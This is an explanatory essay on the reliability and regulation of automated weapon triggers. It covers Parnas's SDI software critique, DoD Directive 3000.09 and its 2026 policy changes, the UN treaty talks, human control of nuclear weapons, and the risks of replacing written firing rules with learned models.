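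It is difficult to ensure that the groups fail independently. They would probably run the same programs, and the same new decoy could deceive all of them. If there is even a 1% chance of an error that every group shares, the chance of near-total failure rises from one in 110 million to about 1%. Engineers could give the groups different software, but they would then have to write and test several programs, and each program's developers would know equally little about the decoys.

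The groups would not share the work evenly either. The panel estimated that only about 2.5% of the orbiting weapons would be within range if the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place. A few groups would then face nearly the whole attack, and the panel noted that programs that run perfectly under a light load may fail under a heavy one. The panel's design made the software easier to build and to test in parts, but it left Parnas's point about an unknown enemy mostly unanswered.

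### Comparisons with other systems

Officials in the SDI programme also replied that the armed forces had deployed Minuteman and Aegis without testing either as a complete system. The comparison with Minuteman is limited because Minuteman missiles do not have to cooperate in flight or recognise an enemy's decoys. Aegis does have to recognise hostile objects, but its crews can first test their rules against real traffic.

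The long-distance telephone network was another large, dependable computer system, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, it became dependable only after long use and many modifications. The study quotes a letter in which Parnas wrote that "software systems become trustworthy after real use, not before." Callers found the network's errors, and a lost call did little harm.

The space shuttle provided evidence for both sides. The Eastport panel observed that the shuttle's software had never failed during the critical parts of ascent and descent. The Office of Technology Assessment described a launch that the shuttle's computers had stopped. Four computers ran the same program, and a fifth ran a different one as a backup to protect against errors. Shortly before lift-off, the fifth caused an error because it could not synchronise with the others. The engineers postponed the flight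 for a day, but a missile defence could not postpone its response to an attack.

### Deterrence by an imperfect defence

The best reply to Parnas was that the defence did not have to be perfect. The Eastport panel expected early versions to make a Soviet attack less certain to succeed. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the SDI programme never adopted a leakproof shield as its goal. If a defence stopped 99% of 5,000 warheads, 50 would still get through. That would be a catastrophe for cities, but an attack meant to destroy every American missile silo would fail.

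Officials planned to get useful protection from a weak defence by using a method they called adaptive preferential defence. Interceptors in orbit would first destroy some missiles at random. Computers would then work out where the remaining warheads were going and use the ground-based interceptors to protect the important targets with the fewest warheads coming towards them.

Suppose 200 warheads attack 100 silos, two to each, and the orbiting weapons destroy 20% of the warheads. On average, 4 silos then face no warheads, 32 face one and 64 face two. If the defence has 20 ground-based interceptors that never miss, and uses them to protect silos facing one warhead, 24 silos survive. If it fires the same interceptors at random warheads, only about 9 survive.

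This gain depends on coordination, however, because the computers have to predict where every warhead will land, share the results and choose which silos to leave undefended. The Eastport panel wrote that setting such priorities needed information from the whole defence. As the United States relied more on the plan to make a defence that let some warheads through useful, it could rely less on the panel's separate groups to make the software trustworthy.

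Soviet planners might hesitate to attack even if they thought the American software had only an even chance of working, but American leaders would need far more confidence in it before they gave up their own nuclear missiles and relied on the defence. Parnas's argument is very strong against relying on the defence in this way, but it does not show that the defence would fail to worry an attacker. The attacker's uncertainty would disappear if they obtained the program and found a serious error in it before the defenders did.

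### The 1988 assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment had advisers from both sides, including Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport panel, but it mostly agreed with Parnas. It found a significant probability that the defence would suffer a "catastrophic failure", defined as a loss of at least 90% of its performance, in its first use in war. It gave no figure for this probability but said it was large enough to take seriously. It also thought the system might fail even the more realistic tests that engineers could devise in peacetime.

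*SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*, a 1988 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, found no adequate model for developing missile-defence software. American engineers had experience only with defences like Safeguard, which attacked warheads near the end of their flight. Adding weapons to attack missiles in the boost phase would bring in untried technology, and adding weapons for the middle of the flight would probably make the software more complex than any in existence. Engineers would also have to keep changing the program as Soviet weapons changed, and each change might introduce a new error.

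The study discusses Parnas's suggestion for measuring trust, in which testers would choose inputs and internal states at random and look for a catastrophic result. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of such a result would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, far fewer than the limits for nuclear warheads would require, and a simulator could run them. But the result holds only if the test cases come from the same range of conditions as the real attack. An enemy has good reason to choose an attack outside that range, which more tests of the same kind would not cover.

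SDI officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that the software problems were manageable and that the software could be adequately tested. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favoured the programme, called the critics' claims incorrect. But the programme's own report on testing, *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, found a gap between the testing it would need and the technology it expected to have. This finding supports the critics, and it carries more weight than the officials' assurances because the programme had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty. The United States never built the system, so neither side's prediction was tested.

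### How far the argument reaches

Several of Parnas's steps apply to weapons much simpler than SDI, though few apply to all of them.

| Claim | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Events may differ from what the authors of the rule expected | Every automated trigger, from mines to missile warning |
| Nobody can stage the real event as a test | Mainly nuclear systems, such as attack warning, Perimeter and national missile defence |
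| Nobody can correct the program in time | Systems whose first battle may be their last |
| A small number of failures makes the system useless | Defences that must stop everything |

The solar storm of 1972 and the Patriot clock both support the first of these claims. But the Navy could replace its mines and the Army could correct Patriot, because those wars continued after the failure. Phalanx gunners can fire at real targets on a range, which is a much better test than a simulation, even if a target drone is easier to hit than an enemy's newest missile. For such weapons, Parnas's argument is a reason to expect errors and keep looking for them, but not to distrust the weapon altogether.

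The dispute was mostly about failure to fire rather than false firing, partly because most of the proposed weapons could not damage anything on the ground. For this reason, the Eastport panel thought a purely defensive force might need less human control than nuclear missiles. However, the Office of Technology Assessment warned that an unsafe system might accidentally destroy a satellite, a space station or a shuttle. If it had destroyed a Soviet missile-warning satellite during a crisis, Moscow might have mistaken the accident for the first step of an attack.

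### Golden Dome

The United States returned to the idea in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a national missile defence that his administration later named Golden Dome. The order covers attacks by major and smaller powers, and it calls for interceptors in space to strike missiles in the boost phase. Computers have become much faster since 1985 and the armed forces have gained decades of experience in intercepting missiles, but these changes do not give programmers advance knowledge of an enemy's decoys or let them rehearse a full nuclear attack.

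The boost phase still lasts only minutes, and an interceptor needs part of that time to reach its target. Unless officials approve the firing rules in advance, they will have to recognise an attack and authorise a response in the time left. Waiting for their approval may make the interceptor arrive too late, but firing without it could hit a harmless space rocket whose launch looks like an attack.

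How much confidence people need in the software depends on what the defence is for. A limited defence that stops one or two missiles from a small arsenal can tolerate many of the weaknesses Parnas described, and testers can stage a fairly close approximation of that attack. In May 2025 Trump predicted a success rate close to 100%. Achieving that rate against a large Russian or Chinese attack would be the hardest version of the problem, because the software would have to work almost perfectly in a battle that nobody has been able to rehearse.

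## Legal and policy limits on automated firing today

The law of war applies to automated triggers as it does to other weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions to protect them. These duties are hard to carry out when the person who activates a weapon does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. The only treaty rules that set specific limits on automated firing cover mines and torpedoes, and the oldest of these rules date from the Hague convention of 1907. The most detailed public limits are in American policy.

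### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced the version of November 2012. It requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

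Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that engage only equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

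Aegis and Patriot have autonomous modes, so they do not qualify as semi-autonomous weapons, but their usual defensive use falls under the exemption for supervised weapons. A weapon like the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which searched for a ship without supervision, would need the full review.

Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, compares it with the 2023 revision in the commentary *Noteworthy*. The 2012 exemption for supervised weapons applied only if people were in the same place as the weapon and could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version also exempts weapons that operators supervise over a network. Scharre points out that the department could now put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels omits the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation raid.

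The directive's central requirement is that designers allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". This applies to the use of force as a whole, so a commander can satisfy it by deciding where, when and against what to activate a weapon, without approving each target. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. If it did, the senior review would serve no purpose, because no weapon that met the directive's definition of autonomous could pass it.

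Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through the review. The U.S. Congress has since required notification of waivers issued under the directive, in a section of the defence act for fiscal 2026 titled *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

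### Which past failures these limits would have prevented

**Target type.** The exemptions for supervised defence cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. The directive requires senior review of weapons that select people as targets, but does not ban them. This distinction would not have prevented any of the mistaken shootdowns described above, because an airliner or a fighter is equipment with people inside. A narrower description of the target can offer more protection. The British inquiry said Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been based on the threat from Iraq, which might have prevented the Tornado shootdown.

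**Area and duration.** The 2012 version of the directive limited only how long an engagement could last, and the revision added a geographic limit. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within both limits must stop or get further input from an operator. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a ten-minute search of one road and a day-long search of a sea could both comply.

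An area limit would have reduced the Tomahawk missile's risk of finding a neutral ship. The directive excludes mines, so the limit would not have covered those at Hon La. They would have met area or time limits anyway, since they lay where the Navy had put them and had weeks left on their timers when the solar storm set them off. The directive also excludes unguided munitions, which would probably include the *Tang*'s last torpedo because it had no homing sensor.

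**Human judgement.** People ordered the launches from the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, so requiring a person to approve every shot would have changed nothing in either case. That requirement might have saved the F/A-18 near Karbala in 2003, if Hawley and Riggs are right that an order to ready the launchers made an automatic system fire. The directive addresses that mistake more directly by requiring displays and controls to show clearly what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself. A console that met this standard would have shown the officer that readying the launchers would make the system fire.

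The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The crew of the Gettysburg had such controls but gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. A Phalanx engagement can be over in five seconds, so the decision that matters is whether to leave the gun in automatic mode while friendly aircraft or ships are near. Someone aboard an Aegis ship can turn a key to disconnect its weapons, but the operator of an uncrewed vessel has to stop the system over a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

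The department must test weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. In 2012 the tests had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected. Now they have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, because no finite series of tests can cover everything an enemy might do.

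The revision also requires officials to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. This could catch errors like Patriot's clock drift, which a 100-hour test would have exposed. But someone would first have had to notice that crews were running the system for that long.

The directive requires the services to certify that operators understand a system's capabilities and limits under realistic conditions. The Army learned from Patriot in 2003 that rote drills do not achieve this. On the Gettysburg, training to operate with a faulty IFF system would have helped only if the crew had known about the fault, so the directive's requirement for "transparent feedback on system status" is at least as relevant to that case as its rules on training.

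### American changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum specifies no changes to the senior review, the exemptions or the wording on human judgement. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and also says that earlier administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy.

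The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that definition if someone monitored its results and corrected it between engagements, even if they could not stop a particular shot. The directive's definition of a supervised weapon is stricter, since the operator must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

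A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid update if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the judgement of commanders and operators. As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version, though the department may have issued a new one without releasing it.

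Military doctrine had already begun to change. In April, the Pentagon approved a revised publication on joint targeting without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the publication, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes it as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, according to the publication, a human in the loop initiates actions. The publication adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

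A Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because the reply describes the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But Phalanx selects and fires at targets without anyone's approval, so the official's statement can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes systems that follow written rules. The doctrine also does not exempt any weapon from the directive. It matters because it prepares staffs to expect a supervised mode in offensive targeting, where the armed forces have so far used it mainly for defence.

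Hegseth has since pressed for faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026) describes his 28 September memorandum, which bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons.

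The case for skipping a repeat review is strong where drones are killing soldiers who have no defence against them, and an identical review rarely uncovers much. But material changes can be hard to recognise. In 1991, Patriot officials would probably have said that nothing material had changed at Dhahran, since the equipment was the same and was only being run for longer.

The Pentagon is also reorganising its drone forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want a new four-star headquarters for uncrewed weapons to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office preparing the headquarters will also try a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The headquarters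 is still a proposal, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants for it may need legislation.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on subjects including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

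The treaty's seventh Review Conference took up the question in Geneva and ended early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the member states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The conference's president expected the talks to clarify which weapons international law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

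The main positions were these:

- The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which Yeni Şafak cites. American diplomats have long built their position around the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement, as Scharre notes.
- A majority of states wanted a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the midpoint of the conference.
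- The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

The Red Cross also cited an October vote in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. That is well above the campaign's 98, probably because a state can vote for negotiations without committing itself to a binding result. Neither level of support guarantees a binding protocol, since the convention works by consensus and a few determined states can block one.

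There is also a military argument against a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records the view that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. A treaty that also bound those competitors could ease that pressure, but its members would need a way to detect cheating. An inspector cannot easily tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for an operator's approval before firing, and the owner could change that setting after the inspection.

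The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons also depends on what people have thought to predict. In early 1972 a reviewer would probably have classed the American magnetic mines as predictable, because they had a defined target, a fixed place and a timer. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would prevent some future weapons, such as a drone that targets individual soldiers, but it would leave Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx in service. The main limits on those systems would be the restrictions on area, duration and supervision, which the experts still have to finalize.

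### Human control of nuclear weapons

In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The provision states a policy but sets no penalty or inspection procedure. Because it concerns AI, it might not cover a simple relay connecting a sensor to a launcher, although the relay would be just as dangerous.

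In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It has no means of verification and does not bind Russia, which has acknowledged that Perimeter is on duty.

Lowther and McGiffin's proposed American system would have carried out decisions that the president had made in advance. Its supporters could argue that a human still controlled the decision, as Biden and Xi required. The statute would be harder for them to satisfy, because it also calls for human action when the decision is carried out. Neither text requires leaders to wait for anything beyond a warning, so a president who launched because a faulty chip had put 2,020 missiles on a screen would have satisfied both.

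A broader American prohibition has probably lapsed. A framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, on AI, barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" would have covered parts of the warning system. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The White House text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it ordered a classified annex that may. The memorandum cannot repeal the statute, which only Congress can change. The Biden–Xi statement was never legally binding, and its value depends on whether the current American and Chinese governments still regard it as a commitment.

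### Learned models in place of written rules

The triggers described in earlier sections all follow conditions that somebody wrote. To build a learned model, engineers instead show a program many labelled examples, such as radar tracks of missiles and aircraft, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings until its answers match the labels. There may be millions of settings, and no single one corresponds to a condition such as "below 3,000 feet".

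An officer can check a written rule for mistakes before anything goes wrong. A reader of the invented Aegis rule, which fired at fast, low tracks not identified as friendly, could ask what would happen to a friendly fighter with a broken transponder. The British inquiry could read Patriot's criteria and recommend tighter ones. Reading a learned model's settings would not reveal the transponder problem, so someone has to think of that case and test it. The directive requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and Scharre notes that this is often difficult with deep learning.

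Written rules can also be hard to read. Patriot's clock error was in code that programmers could inspect at any time. Once investigators knew where to look, they could calculate exactly how far the range gate would shift after any number of hours. Such a calculation is seldom possible with a learned model.

A learned model may still classify better because it can combine many weak clues. The Aegis rule used identity, range, speed, height and direction. A model might also use the flicker of a radar echo or an object's manoeuvres over the past minute, and so recognise a returning fighter that gives no IFF reply.

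A learned model's advantage over a written rule depends on how closely the war resembles the model's training examples. Suppose the written rule wrongly fires at 1% of harmless objects in all conditions, while the model wrongly fires at 0.1% of those resembling its training examples and 5% of the rest. In a test that uses only familiar objects, the model looks ten times safer. But if more than about 18% of the harmless objects in the war are unfamiliar, the model makes more errors than the written rule. These figures are invented, and assuming a constant 1% error rate is too favorable to the written rule, since old triggers also did badly in conditions their designers had not expected.

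Retraining adds to the testing a weapon needs. A model retrained with new examples may handle some of the old ones differently, so earlier test results are no longer fully reliable. The directive requires another senior review when algorithms "substantially differ", but it does not specify whether a monthly retraining qualifies. Reviewing every retraining would take up much of senior officials' time for a single weapon, while exempting all of them would mean a model could change a great deal in small steps without a new review.

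An enemy may also learn to deceive the model. The British defeated the German magnetic mine after taking one apart. Similarly, someone who captures a drone could run its classifier on a computer and search automatically for patterns that it misclassifies. The directive calls for AI that resists such attacks and spoofing. Engineers can retrain the model against known tricks, much as mine designers added pressure sensors, but they cannot test it against tricks not yet invented.

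There is little public evidence on how well machine-learning models perform in weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a GAO report of 14 October 2026 on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six of the ten officials surveyed had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects continuously after deployment.

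GAO relied on officials' answers and did not measure error rates, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are also too few to show what is typical. The answers on monitoring are still worrying, because monitoring is how the department would discover that a model was operating in conditions outside its training. The Pentagon office that helps staff apply the principles could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

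Supporters of autonomous weapons often answer such concerns by citing older systems. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have had automatic modes since the 1980s, and these have killed few people by mistake relative to the number of aircraft and ships that have passed within their range. The directive exempts supervised defence for much the same reason, and the argument is sound for weapons that closely resemble Phalanx.

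The precedent of older automatic weapons is weaker for a drone that searches for targets with a learned model. The older systems mostly defended a known place against a few kinds of fast object, and their crews kept the automatic modes off much of the time. Their owners also made them safer by studying accidents and changing particular rules, as the Army did with Patriot after three airmen died. After an accident with a learned model, engineers can add the case to the training examples, but they then have to check that the correction has not created errors elsewhere.

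One precaution from Aegis can also be used with a learned model, because it does not require anyone to read the firing rule. Crews test their doctrine statements against real traffic with the weapons disconnected. Engineers could run a learned model the same way for months and count how often it would have fired at something harmless. A long trial near busy shipping lanes would give much better evidence than a set of stored images, but it would include few fighters with broken transponders and no enemy trying to deceive the model.
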